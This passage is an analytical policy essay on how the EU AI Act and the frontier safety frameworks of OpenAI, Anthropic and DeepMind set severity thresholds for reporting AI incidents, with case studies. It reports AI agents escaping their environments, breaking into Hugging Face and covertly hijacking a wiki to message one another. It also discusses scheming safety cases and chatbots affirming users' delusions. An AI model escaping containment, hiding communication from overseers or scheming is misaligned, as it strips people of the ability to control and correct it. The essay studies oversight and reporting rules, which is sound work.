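It sets a fairly low threshold for harm to health. Serious harm can include being admitted to hospital or kept there longer, needing unplanned treatment to prevent lasting damage, or having a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities.

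The threshold for infrastructure is much higher, because a disruption must be serious and irreversible. The draft's examples of irreversible damage include contaminated water, patient records that nobody can restore, and a substation that would take years to replace. A city-wide blackout that engineers fully repaired the next day might not qualify unless it also killed or injured someone. An older EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires organisations to report incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption. The draft treats an incident reported under NIS2 as serious only if it caused severe and irreversible disruption, which excludes near misses.

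The Act's fundamental-rights limb doesn't use the word "serious", but the draft would limit reports under it to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that required no action. One of its examples of a reportable infringement is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Each rejected candidate may have lost only one chance at a job, so this limb can cover harm spread across many people that would be hard to report person by person. But the draft gives no number for "large", and on its wording a grave violation of one person's rights would not count under this limb.

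Property damage is serious if it leaves the property unfit for its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. That minimum is €50 for a €1,000 laptop and €25 million for a €500 million power plant, so a €20 million loss at the plant would fall short while a ruined laptop could qualify. However, according to a footnote, providers should consider the scale, scope and monetary value of harm when they assess seriousness.

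### Indirect causes

The European Commission proposes the usual legal test for causation, which is whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system. A reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm is enough to require a report. Indirect harm also counts. For example, if a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, any harm to the patient from the wrong treatment is an indirect effect of the system. So is a refused loan when a bank relies on a faulty credit score from an AI system.

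The draft excludes harm from unexpected errors by users, but includes harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. This scope is broad enough to make most institutional uses of AI reportable when they go badly wrong.

### Deadlines and widespread infringements

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 73* sets different deadlines for different harms. A voluntary code for general-purpose models has a similar schedule, with an extra deadline for cybersecurity.

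| Event | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Largest models, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the latest permitted dates. Article 73 requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and the incident.

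The closest thing in the Act to an aggregation rule is the definition of "widespread infringement" in Article 3(61). It covers breaches of EU law protecting individuals that affect their collective interests in several member states. One version requires harm in at least two countries other than the one where the breach began or the company is based. The other covers breaches with common features, such as the same unlawful practice, that the same operator commits at the same time in at least three countries. Both versions include likely harm as well as actual harm.

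The Commission's draft mostly rules out using this to report a danger before it does damage. On its reading, a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident, which requires actual harm. The wording of Article 73 partly supports this reading, because its basic duty is to report serious incidents and the two-day rule only changes the deadline. But the two-day rule lists widespread infringements and infrastructure failures as alternatives, and the draft's own introduction describes the duty as applying to both serious incidents and widespread infringements. If the narrow reading holds, the rule groups related harms to shorten the deadline for a report, but small harms never add up to something reportable.

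### The duty on the largest models

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Companies can use the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply.

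The code asks signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights. The deadline does not require death or injury, as California's clauses on weights and loss of control do. There is still some doubt about whether a breach that harms nobody counts, because the code defers to the Act's definitions and the four limbs of Article 3(49) do not include cybersecurity breaches. A breach that exposes personal data could fit the rights limb, and one that ruins a server could fit the property limb.

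The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, but they must consider them when identifying risks. If a near miss suggests that a model's risks may be unacceptable, they must reassess their safety framework. If it materially undermines their argument that the risks are acceptable, they must also update the model's safety report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss through an updated safety report, but only after the company has judged it important enough.

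Near misses can also appear in a report on a later incident. Companies must include patterns that could reasonably be connected to it, such as "individual or aggregate data on near misses". This data is useful for finding causes, but only after the harm has happened. Another provision lets companies combine similar serious incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period. This saves paperwork, but each incident must already be serious, so the provision doesn't allow events below the threshold to be added together.

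*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that a report to the Commission under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies somewhat more willing to report doubtful cases, although a report can still lead to awkward questions.

### Which duties apply now

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The AI Office could not enforce them until a year later.

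It is less clear when Article 73, which covers incident reporting, applies. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. But Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists incident reporting as applying to systems in regulated products since 2 August 2026.

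The conflict may come from the layout of the Act, which puts the rules that classify systems as high-risk in Chapter III and Article 73 in Chapter IX. A company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until the classification rules apply. That is probably the more natural reading, but a manufacturer of AI-controlled machinery would be taking a risk by relying on it without legal advice.

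The guidance is also late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission only consulted on a draft from 26 September to 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. The narrow readings of "large scale" and "widespread infringement" are therefore still proposals.

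Even when Article 73 applies in full, providers won't report every serious incident in one place. Many providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only rights infringements under the AI Act, and the same applies to AI in medical devices. A death caused by such a device would be reported to the authorities under the medical device rules instead.

### Grok's sexualised images

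In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Many of the people were women who had posted ordinary pictures of themselves, and some were children. Grok published the resulting images on X, which usually showed the person in a bikini or underwear. On 9 January 2026, X limited the feature to paying subscribers, and days later it announced it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

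The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023 over earlier research, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group measured the share of sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000 and applied it to the total of some 4.6 million. The New York Times estimated that Grok made about 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of 4.4 million images in nine days.

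Sampling error has little effect on the figure of 3 million, because a share of 65% in a sample of 20,000 images has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise, because 23,000 out of 4.6 million corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, and a count that small has a margin of error of roughly 20% either way.

The larger uncertainty is what the images showed. The campaign group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as well as more explicit ones. It did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs, so some images may have shown consenting adults, people who do not exist, or people who were already in swimwear in the original photographs. The same woman could also appear in many images. The figure of 3 million measures how much sexualised material Grok produced and does not directly estimate how many people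 it harmed.

### One image, one victim or one feature

Grok's image tool is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, because generating images for a social network is not among the usual high-risk uses. If so, Article 73 would not apply even without the postponement. Article 55 fits better if the model behind Grok posed systemic risk. xAI had also signed the code's safety chapter in 2025. No one died, so a duty to report would depend on whether there was harm to health, property or fundamental rights, and on what counts as one incident.

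If each image counts as a separate incident, one image could violate a woman's privacy without infringing rights on a large scale. Under the draft's interpretation, xAI could in theory have produced 3 million images without a reportable infringement. The draft covers high-risk systems, so the AI Office could interpret Article 55 differently, but it would need a similar filter to avoid millions of reports.

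If each victim is an incident, the health limb becomes more important. One woman developing a serious psychological illness after seeing the images would be enough to require a report. But xAI would rarely know about her illness, and the deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

Treating the product feature as the incident works better, because the same function harmed all the victims in much the same way and one company could change it. The number of images then measures the size of the incident rather than the number of incidents. The dispute over volume also matters less, since 1.8 million images would be large-scale by any sensible standard.

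The whole episode is an even broader unit, which would include X's response and the spread of the images. It is useful for an investigation into how the company behaved, but it has no obvious end, because people can repost an image years later. The code's reports have to give start and end dates or the best approximation, so the company that files the report makes the first decision about the boundary.

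### The laws that authorities used

European authorities mostly turned to other laws. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service. The Act requires very large platforms to assess risks before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact, so the Commission could question the launch without deciding how many incidents had followed.

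Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The regulation applies even to the processing of one person's data, so the commission did not need to show large-scale harm. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom had already opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act.

The AI Act would have been a weak tool at the time in any case. Providers of the largest models already had to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so. The authorities would also have learned little from a report about the images that they could not already see on X.

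The Digital Omnibus later added a direct ban to the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has prohibited AI "nudification" apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority applying the ban has to examine what a system does and how its provider designed it, but does not have to prove that a victim became ill, count images or decide where one incident ends.

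A ban suits this case because undressing people in images without their consent has no legitimate use for a severity threshold to protect. Bans are generally a poor substitute for reporting, because legislators can ban only what they already know about. This ban started about eleven months after the images appeared.

### Agent escapes and the research exemption

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests for information to 24 August. They went to providers of general-purpose models, and those with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

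In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) made public the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic over escaped agents. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office's questions covered security, including whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

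The Commission may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. A formal case could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The companies' best defence is probably that the Act does not apply to research. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI has described the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in as an internal research model that it never released.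 Its agents reached the real world by escaping, which is hard to describe as a real-world test that OpenAI was conducting.

But the exemption for unreleased models does not obviously cover one of the two models in the break-in, which was already public. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. Stanciuc's account includes a similar argument, that the escapes could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more broadly that the Act may cover models that companies use internally and never release.

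The Commission's own explanation of the Act gives some support to that broader view. A company that builds a model into its own AI system and puts the system into service can count as having placed the model on the market. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. It is less clear how this applies to a prototype that a company is only testing, particularly if the testing is outside the EU.

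*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. The next escape could involve only an unreleased model, and then the case for exemption would be much stronger. Exempting such a model would be strange, because a company's newest prototype is often its most capable model and the one whose behaviour it understands least.

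OpenAI also filed a report on the earlier incident in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed receiving the report but won't give the date, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay". Nobody has shown any measurable harm from the takeover, and it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. Even a very low threshold depends on someone noticing the event, and in this case outside researchers discovered it.

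### The four test events under EU rules

Assume that each event takes place in the EU and involves a released model with systemic risk, whose provider has signed the code.

- Event A (60 deaths at once) is reportable within ten days, as it would be with one death.
- Event B (3 deaths in each of 40 cases) is reportable from the first case in which the provider learns that its model was probably involved, without any need to add the cases together.
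- Event C (two million losses of $600) is reportable if the AI Office treats the losses as serious harm to property or a large-scale infringement of rights, but the Act does not settle whether it should add them up.
- Event D (the harmless escape that could have killed 10,000) needs no incident report if it was only a near miss, though the provider may have to update its safety report, and the five-day rule could apply if the escape involved a serious cybersecurity breach.

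## AI companies' own severity lines

AI companies set severity thresholds for themselves before legislators did. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, such documents became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. California now requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but each company still chooses most of what goes into it.

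### How much harm counts

OpenAI sets a higher threshold in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and a lower one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, gives no number. Google DeepMind doesn't give one either, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found when they examined one of its safety arguments for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

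| Document | Amount of harm | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None given |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No number, but "existential threats" are an example | None given |
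| Google DeepMind, 2025 paper on technical safety | No number, but enough to "significantly harm humanity" | Incident |

OpenAI's higher threshold is 40 times its lower one for people and 200 times for money, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. The lower threshold closely follows California's but leaves out serious injuries. OpenAI presents these amounts as examples of what it covers, so it could still plan for an incident that injures many people.

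Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and it covers California's numerical thresholds in a separate document. The closest it comes to a threshold of its own is a footnote on new chemical and biological weapons, which concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. That is similar in scale to the "several million fatalities" in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025).

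Anthropic is much more precise about capabilities. One of its thresholds is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. In the policy's example, a year's progress would then equal an 81-fold increase in scale instead of the usual 9-fold.

DeepMind doesn't specify exactly how much harm counts as severe, because it thinks society should decide. But it does exclude any harm that happens regularly, such as a self-driving car crash, since cars with human drivers often have fatal crashes. This rule excludes harms because they are familiar, even though familiar harms can add up to very large totals.

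### From a threshold to a safeguard

In the Preparedness Framework, the amount of harm is the start of a longer process:

1. OpenAI looks for AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm.
2. It tracks a capability closely only if the risk passes five tests. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", which means that nobody could cause the same harm with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.
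3. Each tracked category gets two capability levels. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model opens up a new one.
4. Before release, staff test whether the model has reached either level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.
5. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what they are.

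Three categories currently pass OpenAI's five tests: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI based the tests partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework, so Meta may filter risks in a similar way.

This process can restrain a company before anyone is hurt, when a rule based on deaths or losses would not yet apply. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

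Anthropic's policy used to work in much the same way, committing the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. Its thresholds now mostly determine what a developer should have to argue convincingly, for example that small groups will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

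A mistake early in such a process affects the later steps. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Leaving out a whole category of risk has a larger effect, because OpenAI then sets no levels for that risk, runs no tests for it and requires no safeguards. It also has no test results that could show the omission was a mistake.

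### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the old definition of the Critical level, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) described this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

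OpenAI's stated reasons were that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which depend on a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need solutions across society. It still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and it said it would keep studying persuasion and investigating influence operations.

The company did not say which of the five tests persuasion failed. It may have been more than one, since propaganda is old and its effects are hard to measure. The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy is probably the hardest to meet. A campaign to mislead voters can take months, which gives opponents time to respond, so it could fail this test however much damage it did. The test therefore excludes a lot of diffuse harm, although the Preparedness Framework doesn't require a single incident and its severity threshold alone would allow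 scattered harms to be added up.

Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI. The company could also have taken the less drastic step of moving persuasion to its list of "research categories", as it did with nuclear and radiological risks in the same revision. That list is for capabilities that do not meet the tests but could still contribute to severe harm.

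Manipulation returned a year later in the Frontier Governance Framework, as one of four systemic risks that match those in the EU's code of practice. For the other three, OpenAI estimates probability and severity and sets three tiers of capability. It does neither for manipulation, and calls its approach there "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release often deals with influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. That is plausible, because the effect of a message depends on who sees it and how often, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But without tiers, OpenAI has not said what level of manipulative ability would lead it to hold a model back.

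Anthropic's thresholds cover weapons, automated research and misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Manipulation comes up mainly as something a misaligned model might do to its users. Concerns outside the policy would include most political persuasion, and the company leaves these concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

DeepMind's paper on scheming, by contrast, lists persuasion alongside cyberattacks as an example of severe harm. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, so it has to consider harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

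### Reviewing a claim about "severe harm"

DeepMind's paper contains a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind says a model could do this only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation well enough. The company's tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

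When Barrett and colleagues reviewed the argument, they found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained why it gave no assurance about lesser harms. They couldn't assess the claim without a definition, so they wrote one that counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based this definition on New York's RAISE Act and a risk scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

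Whether DeepMind's argument works depends on how much damage counts as severe. The company assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to cause it. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its faulty software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes.

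Losses from the CrowdStrike failure exceed the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the Knight Capital loss is less than half that amount. Neither would be a counterexample at OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. A higher threshold makes it easier to claim that a model cannot cause severe harm, so a claim that gives no amount is very hard to disprove.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to approve a release or had published it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for release decisions, which may be unfair to an exploratory paper. Their objection to the missing definition holds either way.

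They also note that DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, but leaves out harm from simple mistakes. Event B (3 deaths in each of 40 cases) could easily be that kind of harm.

### What happens after an incident

The Preparedness Framework mainly requires a new assessment when OpenAI releases a more capable model or significantly changes how people can use an existing one. It has no specific rule for near misses, but OpenAI must review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected. A near miss or a series of small failures could be such evidence. However, OpenAI doesn't have to add up the failures or hold a review after any particular number of them. The provision also concerns safeguards against tracked risks, so it would help little with repeated harm from persuasion.

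The Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents in more detail, and allows investigations of serious ones to feed into risk assessments. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must update its report on a model if it has good reason to think that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. OpenAI's internal response plan also covers more kinds of incident than the law requires the company to report. Staff look for root causes, which could help them spot the common flaw in Event B, but the framework does not require them to add up the harm from related incidents.

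Anthropic's plans for highly automated AI research could catch near misses earlier. The company intends to keep logs of all critical development work, use AI to search them for concerning behaviour, and publish noteworthy findings in its regular Risk Reports, so a harmless escape could appear in a report. DeepMind's safety case applied to immediate successors of the model, but only for four months. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers define what would trigger a reassessment and use near misses to update their list of hazards and their estimates of the remaining risk.

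OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after the Hugging Face break-in and its first assessment of Astra. It already uses new monitoring software that checks a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin, and is compulsory for a major stage of training for the company's most capable models.

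In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for deciding whether training should continue, including a section on investigating misalignment incidents. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. It does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework since. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it used that version to rate Astra.

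OpenAI is therefore more likely to notice a near miss than it was in July, but it has not yet published a new rule on when a near miss would reopen a model's rating.

### Do other policies cover the smaller harms?

OpenAI defends its high threshold by arguing that the most severe risks need attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. Anthropic likewise wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophes it considers most important. Thorough testing takes up a lot of scarce experts' time, so a long list of lesser risks could take time away from testing for the worst ones. Some catastrophes may also happen without smaller incidents first, so it would be a serious mistake for a company to wait for minor biological attacks before planning for a major one.

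A usage policy tells customers what they may not do, and the company can ban those who break the rules. A tracked category in OpenAI's safety framework requires tests before release, a review by senior staff and a level at which release must wait. OpenAI also publishes the test results for major releases. Persuasion lost these protections when OpenAI moved it to other policies.

Dividing risks among several documents also makes it easier to miss one. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.6, and then Astra, without publishing the risk tiers described in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says that it is confident it complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

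OpenAI may have a good legal answer, because it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But its Preparedness Framework covers loss of control only in part. The research categories include long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, and a High model needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, but neither research category is a tracked category with its own capability levels. The Midas Project's claim that the framework has no assessment for loss of control is therefore slightly too strong. If OpenAI also leaves out the tiers for loss of control, neither framework gives the public a rating for the kind of failure that happened in July.

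The defence is weakest on the use of small incidents to predict large ones. Suppose a company expects one escape in every 1,000 test runs and thinks that one in 100 escapes would cause severe harm, so it expects 0.01 severe events per 1,000 runs. If it then sees ten escapes in 1,000 runs, its estimate should rise to about 0.1, even if all ten were harmless. A company can reasonably plan only for very large harms, but it still needs to count small incidents to estimate how likely those harms are.

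### The four test events under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Of the four events, only Event D reaches the threshold for severe harm, assuming OpenAI has rated the model High for cybersecurity.

- Event A (60 deaths at once) is far below "thousands", so OpenAI has to review its safeguards only if the deaths suggest that they failed.
- Event B (3 deaths in each of 40 cases) is also far too small at 120 deaths, and an ordinary malfunction would not fall into any tracked category.
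- Event C (two million losses of $600) comes to $1.2 billion, less than 1% of even $200 billion, though a wave of AI-assisted fraud could show that safeguards against cyberattacks had failed.
- Event D (the harmless escape that could have killed 10,000) involves severe potential harm and should lead to a review if OpenAI was relying on the test environment to contain the model, but the framework does not say how to take account of the 1 in 100 chance.

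## Chatbots and mental distress: harm without a single incident

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy). That is more than half a million people a week. ChatGPT may be harming some of them, but no single incident connects them, so a severity threshold like California's cannot count them together.

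### How many people show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for three kinds of distress. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites 800 million weekly users at about the same time. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million by February 2026.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
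|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The last column assumes that the rates stayed the same, since OpenAI does not appear to have published newer ones. The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of distress. The same people may also return week after week, so multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total. Gomez and colleagues describe the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counts signs of suicidal planning or intent separately, at about twice the rate.

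The signs are so rare that small detection errors can greatly change the estimate. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 3 users in every 10,000, it would produce 240,000 false alarms among 800 million users, more than 40% of the 560,000. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

### Signs of illness and harm from a product

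The 560,000 people may be ill, but OpenAI does not estimate how many of them ChatGPT made worse. Psychosis existed long before chatbots, and people who have it also use chatbots for ordinary things such as recipes. Some may get help sooner because a chatbot advises them to see a doctor.

To measure the harm, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have shown these signs without the chatbot. If 7 users in every 10,000 show signs and 6 of them would have done so anyway, ChatGPT would account for about 80,000 of the 560,000. If all 7 would have done so anyway, it would account for none.

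The cleanest comparison would randomly assign similar people to use a chatbot or not, then count how many in each group became ill. That would be slow, and it would be unethical to include people whom researchers expected to be at risk. A more practical study would follow similar users and non-users over time, with medical records from before the users started. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that would do part of this by comparing patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment. The planned study could show whether a patient's symptoms began before the conversations, but a study of patients alone can't show how many users stay well.

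The best clinical count so far comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a search of the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at an American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. It found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose notes described chatbot use that worsened their psychosis. The reviewers judged that a chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases. In only 3 did it seem to have set off symptoms in someone previously healthy.

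The true number could be much higher, because a case appears in the records only if a clinician wrote about the patient's chatbot use. The 0.013% is also not comparable with OpenAI's figures, although Bergson and colleagues say it "converges" with them. It is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are shares of users and messages in a single week.

Doctors disagree about what the evidence shows so far. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* could not establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Individual cases often have other causes too. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose episode was drug-induced, although a chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. But Søren Dinesen Østergaard, quoted in Aarhus University's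 *New research*, argues that doctors know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. His study of Danish health records found a clear increase in entries about potentially harmful chatbot use, though some of the increase could reflect more users and more alert clinicians.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured the "disempowerment potential" of chatbot conversations, which is their potential to lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

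The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations.

The most common severe kind was potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed there were elaborate plots against them. The other two severe kinds each occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would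 have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

The study also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had drafted. It found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people rarely return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. The AI model's ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a conversation that a human rated moderate could still count as severe.

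Gomez and colleagues cite the study as showing that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The mix of users who leave ratings may have changed over that year, so the trend is much less certain than the December rates. Users in that sample rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction could mistake a growing problem for an improvement.

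### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules for escalating AI incidents would catch harm of this kind. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from older rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an existing exemption, such as one for military use, exclude it?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these means escalation without proof of harm.
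4. Does the event share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assessors treat them as one cluster.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Assessors could escalate an event for international coordination, issue an alert to share information or offer support, or discard it.

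| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; websites that seeded AI training data with Russian disinformation |
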